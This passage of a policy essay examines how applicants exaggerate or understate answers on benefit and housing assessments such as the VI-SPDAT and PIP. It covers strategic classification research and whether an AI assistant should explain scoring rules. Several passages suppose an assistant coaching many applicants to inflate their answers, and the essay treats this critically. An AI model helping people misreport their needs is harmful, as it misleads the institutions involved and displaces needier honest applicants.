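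Most of the evidence on how people shape their answers to the VI-SPDAT is testimony. Alaina Boyer, research director of the National Health Care for the Homeless Council, told Herner that her organisation's clients had heard for years that they must hide a drug or alcohol problem to get into a programme. Staff now ask clients to tell them everything for a questionnaire on which admitting the same problem raises their score, a situation Boyer called "a huge conundrum".

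A caseworker who explains this change is coaching the client. The explanation might help the woman in the shelter to be frank about her drinking, or prompt a client who rarely drinks to discover a drinking problem. Caseworkers differ in how much they say. Nathan Scarlett, an outreach worker in Nashville, told Herner that he describes the survey as a measure of how vulnerable someone is on the street or in a shelter, and tells clients that their score doesn't matter as long as they complete it. (In Nashville, completing it could also open the way to $1,000 towards moving costs.)

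If a client's score seemed too low, Nashville's caseworkers could also argue for the client at a meeting held every two weeks, without changing the answers. Judith Tackett, who ran the city's homelessness office, said these meetings existed because nobody can be judged completely on paper. This is open advocacy rather than gaming, since others at the meeting know the caseworker is making a case and can question her. But it favors clients who have a caseworker, especially a persuasive one.

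There seems to be no good estimate of how often clients or caseworkers give false answers on the VI-SPDAT. The incentives to exaggerate are clear, and the findings from Mexico and Indonesia make it likely that some people respond to them. But the same findings suggest that shame and distrust lead many people to understate their needs.

VI-SPDAT scores show racial disparities. A 2019 analysis, which Herner quotes, examined results from six communities. Race predicted the result on 11 of 16 subscales, and most subscales were better at picking up vulnerabilities that white respondents were more likely to report. This put people of colour at a disadvantage in the queue for housing. In Nashville, Black people made up 45% of those counted as homeless on one night in January 2020 but 28% of the city's population.

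The disparity could have arisen without anyone gaming the questionnaire. Boyer suspects that self-report is partly to blame. One question asks how often the respondent has talked to the police in the past six months, whether as a witness, a victim or a suspect, and a Black respondent may have good reason not to discuss that with a stranger. If she is right, some of the disparity comes from people reporting fewer problems than they have. The questionnaire may also ask about the wrong problems, in which case the disparity would remain even if everyone answered frankly.

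The National Alliance to End Homelessness has reported complaints that answers vary by interviewer, which can also happen without gaming. Suppose a woman tells a stranger in October that drinking will not make it hard for her to keep a home, then tells a worker she trusts in January that it will. She may have learned which answer raises her score, but she may also have started telling the truth, or her drinking may have got worse. A rise in scores between assessments is therefore weak evidence of gaming unless someone checks the answers against another source.

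OrgCode complained that communities treated the tool's score as the decision. That problem would be just as serious if every respondent had been honest, so OrgCode's choice to stop developing the tool is not evidence of gaming either.

### Checking the answers

Institutions have mostly responded to false answers by checking what applicants say. Mexico's home visits seem to be the most thorough method, and they uncovered many hidden possessions, but Coady and Parker found that many ineligible households still got into the programme. They warned that efforts to reach more poor families in better-off areas would probably bring in many more ineligible ones unless verification improved. They also found that many eligible families were left out, mainly because they had not heard of the programme or because money had run out in poor areas, and better checks would not have helped families who never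 applied.

Colombia has relied more on comparing the register with other official records. By 2016 its planning department, the DNP, was running monthly checks against health insurance data, which show deaths, and pension contributions, which show earnings. The checks exposed some flagrant cases, such as a family that had told interviewers it had no income although the father was earning more than 6.4 million pesos a month. They also led officials to suspend the entries of 150,635 people who had died, though a family that does not report a death may be grieving or disorganised rather than dishonest.

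According to DNP (2016), the checks had identified a total of 384,000 inconsistent cases by August 2016, equal to about 1% of the 35.8 million people then on the register. The DNP planned to extend the checks to 24 databases. El Cronista's *Sisbén cambia para siempre* (2026) reports that about 30% of registered households changed category after the DNP compared their details with other agencies' data in 2026. Neither figure measures gaming. The 2016 checks could detect only a few kinds of error, and a household could change category in 2026 just because its old details were out of date.

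Verification can also hurt honest people. Besides matching records, Colombian officials began marking households for suspension if they reported changes in sensitive answers, such as the type of dwelling or level of education. This would flag a family that falsely claimed to have moved from a house to a single room, but also one that had just been evicted, when it most needed help. People flagged this way need a quick way to show that the change was real, such as a home visit. The reform approved in 2016 allowed for visits where the data suggested manipulation.

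Records are most useful for facts that an office already documents, such as wages, deaths and hospital stays, but many VI-SPDAT questions ask about other things. Santa Clara's form asks whether anybody forces or tricks the respondent into doing things, whether she has planned activities that make her happy, and whether a physical health problem means she would need help to get or keep housing. The last question is closer to what a housing programme needs to know than a list of diseased organs is, but answering it takes judgement, and a medical file may not contain the answer.

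Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, largely replaced self-reported answers with administrative records for ranking homeless people for housing. Applicants have little opportunity to exaggerate, and coaches have little influence, because neither supplies the information used in the ranking. Someone who is too proud to mention his hospital stays also no longer loses his place for leaving them out.

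But using records does not eliminate under-claiming. Someone who avoids hospitals out of fear, or who was treated in another county, may have few records and look healthier than he is. With a questionnaire, a caseworker who took the time or a well-designed assistant could have drawn those facts out of him. When the ranking depends on records, someone would have to help him earlier, by getting him to a doctor, or afterwards, by showing officials what is missing from their files.

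## Does coaching one applicant harm the others?

A small invented example shows how advice to one applicant for a rationed good can change what the others get.

### Ten applicants and three homes

Suppose ten people apply for three subsidised flats. Each has a true level of need between 0 and 20, which nobody can observe directly. The housing office ranks them with a questionnaire scored on the same scale. Without coaching, nine answer accurately. The tenth, Ben, is too proud to mention his seizures, so he scores 9 when an accurate account would give him 17.

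The table compares their scores when nobody gets coaching with their scores when an assistant coaches Grace to exaggerate, when an assistant helps Ben tell the truth, and when assistants coach all ten to exaggerate.

| Applicant | True need | Nobody gets coaching | Grace exaggerates | Ben tells the truth | Everyone exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 19 | 19, home | 19, home | 19, home | 20 |
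| Ben | 17 | 9 | 9 | 17, home | 20 |
| Carla | 15 | 15, home | 15, home | 15, home | 20 |
| Dev | 14 | 14, home | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| Ella | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| Farid | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Grace | 8 | 8 | 16, home | 8 | 20 |
| Hugo | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Iris | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Jack | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Total true need of the three who get homes | | 48 | 42 | 51 | about 32 on average |
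| Pairs in the right order, out of 45 | | 41 | 36 | 45 | none, all tied |

The last row takes every possible pair of applicants and counts how often the needier one has the higher score.

Dev loses the same home whether Grace exaggerates or Ben tells the truth. Both cases look the same to Dev, because he answered honestly and lost out after somebody else got advice. But Grace needs the home less than he does, while Ben needs it more, so Ben's true account makes the ranking match need. Without the advice, Dev would have had a home only because Ben hid his illness. Dev can fairly complain that the town has three flats for ten people, but hardly that Ben told the truth. So the fact that coaching displaced somebody doesn't show that it was unfair.

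When everyone exaggerates, the office can't tell the applicants apart and has to choose some other way. If it draws lots, each person has a three in ten chance. Ana, Carla and Dev are no longer sure of a home, and the other seven gain a chance of one. The three neediest people would all get homes in only one draw out of 120. The office could instead go by date of application, but that would bring back the first-come, first-served system that the VI-SPDAT's designers wanted to replace.

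Honest applicants would also be at a serious disadvantage. If Ana alone refused to exaggerate, her true score of 19 would put her last, even though she needs a home most.

If all ten applicants exaggerated by exactly one point, the order and the result would stay the same. In practice, some would exaggerate more than others, so the ranking would partly measure how willing each person was to lie.

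The example also assumes that honest answers measure need, but the racial disparities in VI-SPDAT scores are one reason to doubt this. According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), the Los Angeles housing authority once used the scores to order the queue, but has since revised the questionnaire and now uses the score to help decide eligibility rather than priority. If a questionnaire had underrated Grace's need, her exaggeration might have corrected the error. But an assistant that inflates scores does so for anyone who asks, and there is no reason to expect that the people who ask will be the ones a questionnaire underrates.

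### When the help is an entitlement

Now suppose the same ten people apply for an entitlement that requires a need of 12 or more. Without coaching, Ana, Carla, Dev and Ella receive it, but Ben, who also qualifies, does not. Helping Ben answer truthfully adds a correct award and takes nothing from the others. Grace's exaggeration adds a wrong award, but Dev still receives his. If everyone exaggerates, the state makes ten awards when only five people qualify.

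Any harm to other claimants comes later, through the cost. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to January 2026* (2026) puts the number of people entitled to PIP in England and Wales at 3.9 million, so one false claim makes no visible difference. Many false claims would. If one in a hundred of those people had an award that honest answers would not have earned, there would be 39,000 such awards. Even at £28.70 a week, the lowest rate in 2024, they would cost about £58 million a year. (The one in a hundred is only an illustration.)

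Governments sometimes tighten criteria to save money, even when nobody has cheated. After legal judgments widened entitlement to PIP, DWP's *Changes to Personal Independence Payment regulations* announced new rules to restore what the department called the original intention of the benefit. It said failing to act would cost £3.7 billion between 2016/17 and 2021/22.

Suspicion of coaching has also become an argument for stricter checks. *Sickfluencers and AI*, a 2026 report by Lyon and Alencar for the think tank Policy Exchange, describes online groups where members urged each other to "lay it on thick" and suggested using ChatGPT to strengthen their wording. The report recommends medical evidence for every PIP claim and face-to-face assessment by default. Mental health claims would normally require a formal diagnosis, although people on a waiting list could offer other clinical evidence.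 The report shows that such advice exists, but not how many people followed it or won awards they should not have had.

It is less clear whether coaching has caused any tightening so far. The UK government had already decided to hold more face-to-face assessments, and its press release, *Reforms to welfare system set to save £1.9 billion*, gave the backlog of assessments and the savings as reasons. Whatever the motive, some of the harm will fall on honest claimants. Benefits and Work's *PIP face to face assessments seriously reduce success rates* gives examples of what assessors may infer from a claimant's appearance, such as that someone with a tan is in good health. The drop in success rates may come partly from assessors catching exaggeration and partly from their misjudging people who qualify.

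### How an institution should respond to gaming

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. They study how people adapt to a scoring rule, and how an institution should set the rule if it expects them to. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the basic model as a game with two moves. The institution publishes its rule, and each applicant then decides whether to change the facts or answers ("features") that the institution will see.

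An applicant whose true features are x, and who presents features y, gets a payoff of

f(y) − c(x, y)

Here f(y) is 1 if the rule accepts the applicant and −1 if it rejects them, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y, which might be money, effort, the risk of punishment or a bad conscience. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so an applicant makes the change only if it costs less than 2. The institution's payoff is the share of people it classifies correctly, judged by their true features.

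Suppose the same ten applicants seek a benefit meant for people whose true need is at least 12. Each false point costs an applicant 0.45, and Ben's pride is left out. Nobody will add more than four points, because a fifth would bring the total cost to 2.25, more than the benefit is worth. If the office sets the bar at 12, Farid adds two points and Grace adds four, and both get an award they do not qualify for. If the office expects this and sets the bar at 16, Farid would need six extra points and gives up. Ana and Ben already pass, while Carla adds one point, Dev two and Ella four, so all five people who qualify get the benefit and nobody else does.

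Raising the bar is the institution's best response in this example. Hardt and colleagues proved that an institution can efficiently find a nearly ideal rule for a broad class of cost functions, although the problem is computationally intractable in general. In a test on spam from a Brazilian social network, their method classified messages more accurately than a standard method, even when spammers did only a little gaming.

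When applied to benefits, the solution has the unpleasant feature that the office gets every decision right only because Carla, Dev and Ella exaggerate. If Ella tells the truth, she scores 12 and the office refuses her.

### Who pays for a higher bar

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this cost to people like Ella as a rule's "social burden", the average cost that people who truly qualify would have to bear to get accepted. With the bar at 12, the burden on the five qualified applicants is zero. With the bar at 16, the cost is 0.45 for Carla, 0.9 for Dev and 1.8 for Ella, which averages 0.63 across all five. They proved, under fairly general assumptions, that when applicants game the rule, an institution can't improve on its ordinary rule's accuracy without increasing this burden.

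The burden also falls unequally. Suppose a second group has exactly the same needs, but each false point is twice as burdensome for its members, perhaps because they have nobody to advise them. Neither group bears any burden with the bar at 12, but raising it to 16 creates a burden of 0.63 for the first group and 1.26 for the second. Ella's counterpart in the second group would face a burden of 3.6 to get something worth 2, so she would give up. People who refuse to lie are even worse off, since nothing would persuade them to add false points.

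A group can also lose out because its qualified members start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues illustrated this with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Under a simple assumption about how hard it is to raise a score, a stricter threshold widened the gap between the two groups in the burden of qualifying.

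Milli and colleagues discuss an organisation that distributes aid after a disaster. The people who most need aid may find it very hard to change how they appear, which is a reason to keep the bar for eligibility low. But supplies are limited, and people who game the rule use up what others need. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend a bar somewhere between the one that ignores gaming and the one that is most accurate when people game the rule. That seems right for housing too, though a housing office has less freedom because the number of flats largely determines the bar.

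Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, show what happens when an institution must use one bar for two groups and one group can game the assessment more easily. Suppose applicants with a coach can add four points and those without can add only one. The benefit is again for people with a need of 12 or more. A bar of 16 would sort the coached group perfectly, and a bar of 13 would do the same for the uncoached group. If the office compromises on 14, unqualified coached applicants with a need of 10 or 11 get in, while a qualified uncoached applicant with a need of 12 is rejected. Hu and colleagues proved that if the institution chooses its bar sensibly, it wrongly accepts people only from the group that can game the assessment more easily and wrongly rejects people only from the other group.

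Hu and colleagues found that subsidizing gaming for the group without coaches can leave that group worse off. In one of their examples, the institution pays 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs. Because its members can now change their features more easily, the institution raises the bar from about 0.40 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some qualified members of the group now miss out, though all of them got in before. Those who still get in pay more than they used to, even with the subsidy. The advantaged group also does worse, so only the institution gains. Hu and colleagues also describe cases in which the institution and both groups would have preferred that nobody could game at all.

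A free assistant that helped everyone exaggerate would resemble this subsidy, because it would make false answers easier to give for people without a coach. The theorem shows that such help can leave everybody worse off, but not that it usually does. Also, a housing office would neither choose the subsidy nor pay for it.

These models leave out people like Ben. They assume that an applicant who does nothing strategic appears as he really is, so the only reason to change an answer is to look better than he is. They are a good guide to the harm that exaggeration does, but we can learn little from them about helping people who understate their needs.

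### When applicants use language models

Most research on how one applicant's use of a language model affects other applicants concerns job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off coding jobs, and measured how closely each written proposal was tailored to the job. Before language models became common, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. After language models spread, tailoring stopped predicting this, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply.

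Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring by simulating the earlier market without any written signal. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This resembles the town where everyone scores 20, but the effect is milder because employers could still compare prices and reputations.

The comparison with benefits is imperfect. A tailored proposal was informative because it took effort, and able workers found the effort more worthwhile. A man's statement that he cannot grip a knife on four days a week is informative if it is true, however little effort he spent writing it. A language model can therefore make everybody's PIP form equally fluent without making any of the answers less accurate. Assessors would lose something only if they had been treating good writing as a sign of need, and it is a poor one.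 Milli and colleagues give the example of grammatical errors in a job application, which may reveal carelessness in a native speaker but much less about someone writing in a second language. If an assistant corrects the second-language writer's errors, the employer can't mistake them for carelessness.

But invented answers may harm other applicants. If anyone can give a convincing account of severe arthritis, someone who really has it may need to offer more evidence. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models a similar problem among job applicants. In the model, AI lets weaker applicants imitate stronger ones more easily, so the stronger ones have to produce more to stand out. This extra work can outweigh the effort AI saves, even if employers still identify the stronger applicants correctly. The companies that sell the AI can profit, because better help for weaker applicants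 leads stronger ones to buy more.

In Vaccari's model, strong applicants can also turn to evidence that AI can't easily imitate, such as a supervised work trial, which is relatively easy for them. Employers seem to be moving in this direction. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), which Vaccari cites, found that cover letters became less informative and that employers gave more weight to work histories. For benefits, the equivalent would be hospital letters and medical records, which people who avoid doctors may not have.

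*How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) looks more directly at public assistance, although only in a simulation. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, advised 1,000 simulated applicants on how to divide their effort between changing their education, income and working hours, without seeing the scoring rule. Following the advice still raised the applicants' scores by an average of 0.18 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as the standard theory of strategic classification predicted. Most of the recommended effort went into lowering income.

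Xie and colleagues found no evidence that the advice was less fair across groups than the theory's predictions. This is only mildly reassuring, because they assumed that every applicant had a model and followed its advice, which rules out unequal access. Their simulation also doesn't distinguish between people who earn less and people who only report earning less, so it would treat valid and fraudulent benefits claims alike.

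*Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about unequal access to AI tools in hiring. Some job seekers have better tools than others or know more about using them, which makes hiring less accurate and gives those applicants an unfair advantage. Cohen and colleagues propose that the employer also run each CV through a language model, so that applicants who did not polish their own get the same treatment. They proved that if the employer repeats this enough times, the decisions no longer depend on which tools applicants had. A benefits office could use the same method to even out the wording of claims, but it could not use it to discover the seizures Ben never mentioned or to detect that Grace had made hers up.

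### One assistant, millions of applicants

A caseworker advises perhaps a few dozen people at a time, while a popular assistant may advise a large share of all applicants for the same benefit. This could reduce inequality between applicants. In Nashville, meetings about people whose scores seemed too low favoured clients with a persuasive caseworker, and an assistant could give some of the same help to clients without one. Applicants seem to want this. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) reports that people valued caseworkers who pointed out income deductions they could claim, and hoped AI systems would do the same.

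Coaching could also create a new gap between people who use assistants and people who do not. Lyon and Alencar note that people without digital access, who are disproportionately disabled, are less able to adopt the language most likely to win an award.

The gap matters even if an assistant only helps people tell the truth. Suppose that in the town with three homes, Carla and Ella understate their needs, as Ben does, and score 11 and 7. Ana, Dev and Carla would get the homes. But if Ella uses an assistant to describe her life accurately, she scores 12 and gets the third home instead of Carla, who needs it more. Only Ella's answers changed, and they became more accurate, but the allocation got worse because Carla had no help. The remedy is to help Carla too, rather than leave Ella's answers inaccurate. Truthful help is sure to improve a ranking only when it reaches everyone who understates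 their needs, so a developer who cares about fairness should also care about people who never use the assistant.

Exaggerating won Grace a home only because the other applicants did not have the same advice. If an assistant advises all ten applicants to exaggerate, none of them gains an advantage over the rest, and the three neediest lose the advantage they had. Advice to describe their lives accurately still works when all ten follow it, because the homes then go to the three who need them most.

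An assistant's reply is therefore more like a policy than a single favour, and Anthropic advises its Claude models to think about their responses this way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people send the same message as the woman in the shelter, asking what to answer to get housed. Without help, 300 would understate their needs, 600 would answer accurately and 100 would be willing to lie. The assistant cannot tell them apart. If it gives them all the highest-scoring answers, the 100 get what they wanted, some of the 600 may follow them, and the 300 get high scores that no longer move them far up the queue. If it refuses to help anyone, the 300 stay too low in the queue. If it explains the questions and asks about each person's life, it can help many of the 300 while giving the 100 little they could not have made up themselves.

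An advocate for the applicant could object that other people are already exaggerating. Ana finished last in the town where everyone else lied, and an assistant that encouraged her to stay honest would have kept her from getting a home. A single caseworker might reasonably think that her conduct doesn't affect how common lying is, and that her client shouldn't suffer for other people's dishonesty. But if millions of people follow an assistant's advice, its developer helps determine how many of Ana's rivals exaggerate.

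The institution would respond as well. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which applicants repeatedly adapt to a rule and institutions add application requirements. A caseworker who exaggerates for her clients may never attract enough attention to start this loop. An assistant that gave thousands of people the same account of their pain would be much easier to notice, and assessors might come to distrust the phrases it used. The man with arthritis would then have trouble getting them to believe him, even when he described his hands truthfully.

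## Should an assistant explain how an assessment is scored?

Suppose the man with arthritis doesn't want to lie. He has heard that PIP is scored on points, and he asks an assistant which answers earn them. If the assistant refuses, he may submit the form with "I manage" still on it. If it recites the scale, he may start looking for ways to make his answers fit. The right reply depends partly on how the institution scores its questions, and PIP is the easier case because its scoring rules are published in law.

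### How PIP points work

The *Social Security (Personal Independence Payment) Regulations 2013* (2013) list ten daily living activities, such as preparing food, washing and dressing, and two mobility activities. Each activity has a scale of statements called descriptors. Officials choose the one that fits the claimant, then add up the points separately for daily living and for mobility. Eight to eleven points earn the standard rate of that part of the benefit, and twelve or more earn the enhanced rate. Seven points earn nothing. This is the scale for preparing food:

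| Descriptor, in simplified form | Points |
|---|---|
| Can prepare and cook a simple meal unaided | 0 |
| Needs an aid or appliance | 2 |
| Cannot use an ordinary cooker but can use a microwave | 2 |
| Needs prompting from another person | 2 |
| Needs supervision or assistance | 4 |
| Cannot prepare and cook food at all | 8 |

A descriptor generally has to apply on more than half of days, though not all day. Wolverhampton Council tells claimants that needing help at some point in the day is enough.

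Under another rule, officials may decide that a claimant "can" do something only if he can do it safely, to an acceptable standard, repeatedly and within a reasonable time. Advisers often call this the reliability rule. "Safely" means in a way unlikely to harm him or anyone else, during the activity or afterwards. "Repeatedly" means as often as he would reasonably need to. A "reasonable time" is at most twice the longest that someone without the condition would normally take. The regulations don't define "an acceptable standard".

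### How an honest "yes" can mislead

The man says yes when asked whether he can cook, which is true in the ordinary sense because he has a hot dinner every night. But his daughter chops the vegetables four days a week. The regulations define assistance as physical intervention by another person, so her chopping counts, and she does it on more than half the days. He seems to fit the four-point descriptor, although an official might decide that he could manage alone with an adapted knife, which would score two points.

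On the other three days he cooks alone but slowly, and how those days count depends on how long he takes. Suppose someone with healthy hands would take at most 20 minutes over the vegetables, which makes the limit twice that, or 40 minutes. If he takes 50 minutes, he counts as unable to do the job unaided on those days too, but if he takes 30, he counts as able. He has no reason to time himself until somebody tells him the rule, and without a figure the official has to guess. If his bad days fell from four a week to three, the whole result could depend on how long he takes on the other days.

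The regulations define supervision as someone's continuous presence to keep the claimant safe, so his daughter's company in the kitchen does not count by itself. The scale gave him a reason to call it supervision, but doing so would not earn him more points, because supervision and assistance share a descriptor that he can score only once. Someone who knows the points but not the definitions is therefore more likely to make this kind of mistake than someone who knows both.

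Safety is even harder to judge from the form alone. A woman with epilepsy might have a seizure about once a month, without warning. She cooks without trouble on nearly every day, so she too would honestly say yes. But she can't tell which day the seizure will come, so cooking with a pan of hot oil is dangerous every day. *'Safely' in personal independence payment*, Pybus's article for the Child Poverty Action Group, discusses new official guidance on the word and an important decision by the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law. The tribunal held in 2017 that harm does not have to be more likely than not, and that decision-makers must also consider how serious it would be. The woman may well count as unable to cook safely on her own on any day of the month.

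Claimants say that assessors do not always apply the rule either. The Timms Review's interim report, from July 2026, drew on 38,713 responses to a call for evidence. Respondents said that assessments often depended on whether a person could do a task at all. One was told several times during an assessment that pain didn't matter, because the assessor needed only a yes or no on whether the person could technically do the activity. These people chose to respond, so their accounts cannot show how common the problem is. Pickles (2026), in *Why the Timms Review is the wrong answer to PIP*, cites official surveys with much more positive results, including average satisfaction of 93% with the assessment among people who did not yet know the outcome. But a claimant can be satisfied with a polite assessor who asked the wrong question. A claimant who knows the rule can at least add that cooking lunch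 leaves him unable to cook dinner.

The assistant should be more confident about the text of the rule than about how it applies. In *RH v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2025), one issue was whether a man could do activities "repeatedly" when he had to rest before and after them. In *AH v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2026), a panel of three judges considered how "safely" and "to an acceptable standard" apply to people who can follow a route if somebody goes with them. If specialists still disagree about how a word applies, the assistant should tell the claimant so and suggest an adviser.

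### Where reform stands

These rules still apply in December 2026, but the government tried to change them in 2025. It planned to require at least four points on a single daily living activity. Someone who needed aids for four activities and scored two points on each would have had eight points but no daily living award. Parliament did not support the change, and the government set up the Timms Review instead.

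The final report recommends replacing the present assessment with one that looks at a person's barriers, aspirations and extra costs. In the interim, it recommends advocacy support and clearer guidance on describing fluctuating conditions, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system* (2026). The government has so far committed to a fast-track route for people with severe, well-evidenced conditions and to fewer reviews for people unlikely to improve. It plans legislation next year.

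Claimants seem keen to be told more. The Campaign for Disability Justice's *PIP proposals* reports that the review's draft recommendations included greater openness about how officials reach decisions. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Shaping recommendations workshops* (2026) describes events at which 224 people, many with experience of PIP, scored the proposed improvements. Of these, 97% gave better access to advocacy at least eight out of ten, and 96% gave a better form at least eight. But participants also complained that officials often don't follow the existing framework for decisions. Explaining the rules to claimants would not make officials follow them, but it would help claimants notice when officials don't.

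### Criterion questions and proxy questions

The cooking question is about the criterion itself, which is what the institution has decided should qualify a person for help. Other questions, like Indonesia's about televisions, use a proxy, a fact that matters only because it tends to correlate with the criterion. A housing questionnaire may count ambulance rides because people who have frequent emergencies tend to be in danger on the street.

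Explaining a criterion question usually makes the answers better. Once the man understands what "can" means, he gives the official the facts that decide the claim. He could use the same knowledge to lie, but the explanation doesn't make a true answer any less informative.

Disclosing the scoring undermines a proxy more easily. Suppose a housing office ranks 100 applicants, 30 of them severely ill, and secretly gives extra weight to those who report three or more emergency visits in six months. At first, 24 of the severely ill applicants and 14 of the other 70 truthfully say yes, so 63% of the yes answers come from severely ill people. Then applicants learn about the weight, and half of those in each group who would have said no find a way to say yes. Now 27 severely ill people and 42 others say yes, and the share falls to 39%, not much better than the 30% the office would get by picking at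 random. The three severely ill people who still say no are worse off than before, because more applicants now get the extra weight.

Nobody in this example has to lie. Some of the new visitors may really have gone to hospital for complaints they would once have treated at home. An assistant that insisted on true answers could therefore still help to ruin a proxy question by telling people how much it counts towards the score.

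The distinction is imperfect. PIP exists to help with the extra costs of disability, and difficulty with cooking is only a rough guide to those costs. DWP's summary of the Timms Review reports that awards do not consistently reflect the costs people face. But the legal test is the difficulty itself, so a man who truthfully meets it is entitled to his points even if his arthritis costs him very little. By contrast, no housing office thinks an ambulance ride in itself entitles anyone to a flat.

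Housing questionnaires often mix questions about the eligibility criterion with questions about proxies for it. Asking whether a health problem would make it hard to keep a home is close to the criterion, while asking how often someone has spoken to the police is a proxy. An assistant can fully explain how the first kind of question is scored but should be more careful with the second, even when both are on the same page.

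### The case for disclosure

People should be able to know the law that governs them. PIP claimants sign a declaration and can be prosecuted if it is false, but they can hardly answer a legal test completely without knowing what it is. One respondent to the Timms Review said of the form, "It felt like the only way to be successful would be to lie." Someone who thinks "can you cook?" means "have you ever cooked?" might well feel this way. If they learned that pain, delay and danger all count, they might find that they could succeed by telling the truth.

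A claimant also needs to know how the assessment is scored to challenge a decision. He normally has one month to ask DWP to look at its decision again, and should say why he disagrees. If DWP gave him two points for cooking, "You gave me two points for needing an aid, but I need my daughter to do the chopping" is a much better reply than "I am very ill", but he can make that argument only if he knows the scale. If DWP doesn't change its decision, he can take the same argument to an independent tribunal.

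Welfare advisers already work with the scoring rules every day, and some give claimants sample answers. A respondent quoted by the Timms Review complained that the system "can reward confidence, literacy, stamina and support networks rather than need". An assistant that declined to explain the published scale would do little to stop a determined cheat, who could find it in minutes. It would mostly disadvantage people who cannot understand the regulations and have no adviser to explain them.

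Keeping the weights secret can also hide flaws in them. If a housing office's formula undervalues the problems that Black applicants are more likely to report, an applicant who sees only her place in the queue can't discover this. An office could partly address this by showing the formula to independent auditors and to whoever hears appeals, but not to applicants. That would do more to protect applicants as a group than to help any one of them argue her own case.

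### The case for secrecy

People who know how answers are weighted can game an assessment, as happened in Colombia after local officials got the formula. The temptation is greatest close to a threshold. A PIP claimant who needs aids for cooking, washing and dressing, and help with her tablets, has seven points. If an assistant tells her that she is one point short, she will go back through the form looking for another, and even if she is honest, she can convince herself that she qualifies for it.

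Pickles argues that some friction in claiming PIP is necessary, since claimants have to prove that they meet the criteria and taxpayers need to trust the result. She is right that it must be possible to fail the assessment. But this is a stronger argument for asking for evidence than for hiding how the assessment is scored, because claimants who know the scoring still have to prove that they meet the criteria.

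An institution that depends on proxy questions has good reason to withhold its scoring weights. The case is stronger than for other questions because evidence that an answer is true doesn't solve the problem. A hospital can confirm that someone came in three times, but that doesn't show he is among the people the question was meant to find.

Secrecy still harms applicants, including honest ones. Applicants who can't find out how a questionnaire works rely on rumour. In Indonesia some hid televisions that did not count, and in Nashville homeless people had long believed they must hide a drinking problem. An assistant could make this worse by guessing. If it wrongly tells an applicant that a certain answer "probably scores well", she may give a false answer for nothing. A correct guess, repeated to every applicant, would leak the formula.

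### Three possible rules for an assistant

An assistant could freely explain all published criteria, including the points. This is simple, treats the applicant as an adult and gives people without an adviser much of what an adviser would tell them. For PIP it is close to the right rule. Its main drawback is that it could lead to score-led advice, which an assistant can give far more easily than a government PDF can. It also works less well for proxies whose scoring is public, such as the VI-SPDAT, because telling the woman in the shelter what each hospital visit is worth would not help her count her visits.

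A more cautious assistant could explain the criteria but not the weights. It would tell the man that his daughter's help matters and how to think about the slow days, without mentioning the four points. This seems clearly right for a questionnaire with secret weights. The assistant can explain what a question means and what the assessment is for. It can tell the woman in the shelter that such questionnaires generally treat drinking as a sign of need, but that she should ask whether the local programme has rules about it. It should not guess at the weights or help her reconstruct them. For PIP, the same caution achieves little because anybody can look up the points, and it would put someone preparing an appeal at a real disadvantage.

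The third approach is to gather the facts before explaining the scoring. The assistant asks the man who made dinner each night of the past week, how long it took, what he could not do and whether anything went wrong. It writes down his account, asks him to correct it, and only then shows him the scale. If he now remembers that his daughter watches him for safety, the assistant can ask when she started and what happened. He may have a good answer, but he can also compare it with his earlier account and judge whether he is remembering something or talking himself into it.

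The assistant should explain the reliability rule at the start of that conversation, because the man cannot pick out the relevant facts until he knows what "can" means. The rule makes his answers more accurate, while the points mainly show him which answers score well, so the assistant can explain the points later. Its questions will still give some hints, since asking how long the chopping takes more or less reveals that time matters. Wolverhampton Council usefully suggests keeping a diary if a condition fluctuates and answering "don't know" instead of guessing, because officials may treat a guess as fact.

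There seems to be no trial showing that asking for the facts first produces truer answers than showing people the scale first. It also takes longer. The council estimates that doing the form well already takes one to three hours, and a claimant with severe fatigue could give up halfway through a careful interview. Others will have read the scale before they ask for help. An assistant should therefore normally ask for the facts first, but not refuse to help without them. If the man says he just wants to see the points, it should show him the points and the definitions. If he is holding a refusal letter with a week left to challenge it, he has already given his account, and the assistant should go straight to the scale.

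## Where do human advisers draw the line?

Lawyers, welfare advisers and housing assessors all do work that resembles what an AI assistant does with an eligibility assessment. Welfare advisers help people fill in claim forms, and housing assessors ask homeless people questions like those in the VI-SPDAT. Lawyers have argued for generations about whether to explain the rules before asking for the facts. None of the three may make up an applicant's answers, but their other rules differ a good deal, mainly because they work for different people.

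### Preparing a witness

American lawyers have the most detailed rules. The American Bar Association's *The Ethics of Witness Preparation* (Formal Opinion 508, 2023) explains how the association's Model Rules apply when a lawyer prepares a witness to testify. The Model Rules are a template, and each state's own version binds its lawyers. Preparing witnesses is part of the job, and a lawyer who fails to do it may be incompetent. The opinion uses "coach" for improper or doubtful conduct, though it acknowledges in a footnote that a lawyer can also coach a witness to tell the truth.

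Many of the things it forbids are close relatives of things it allows:

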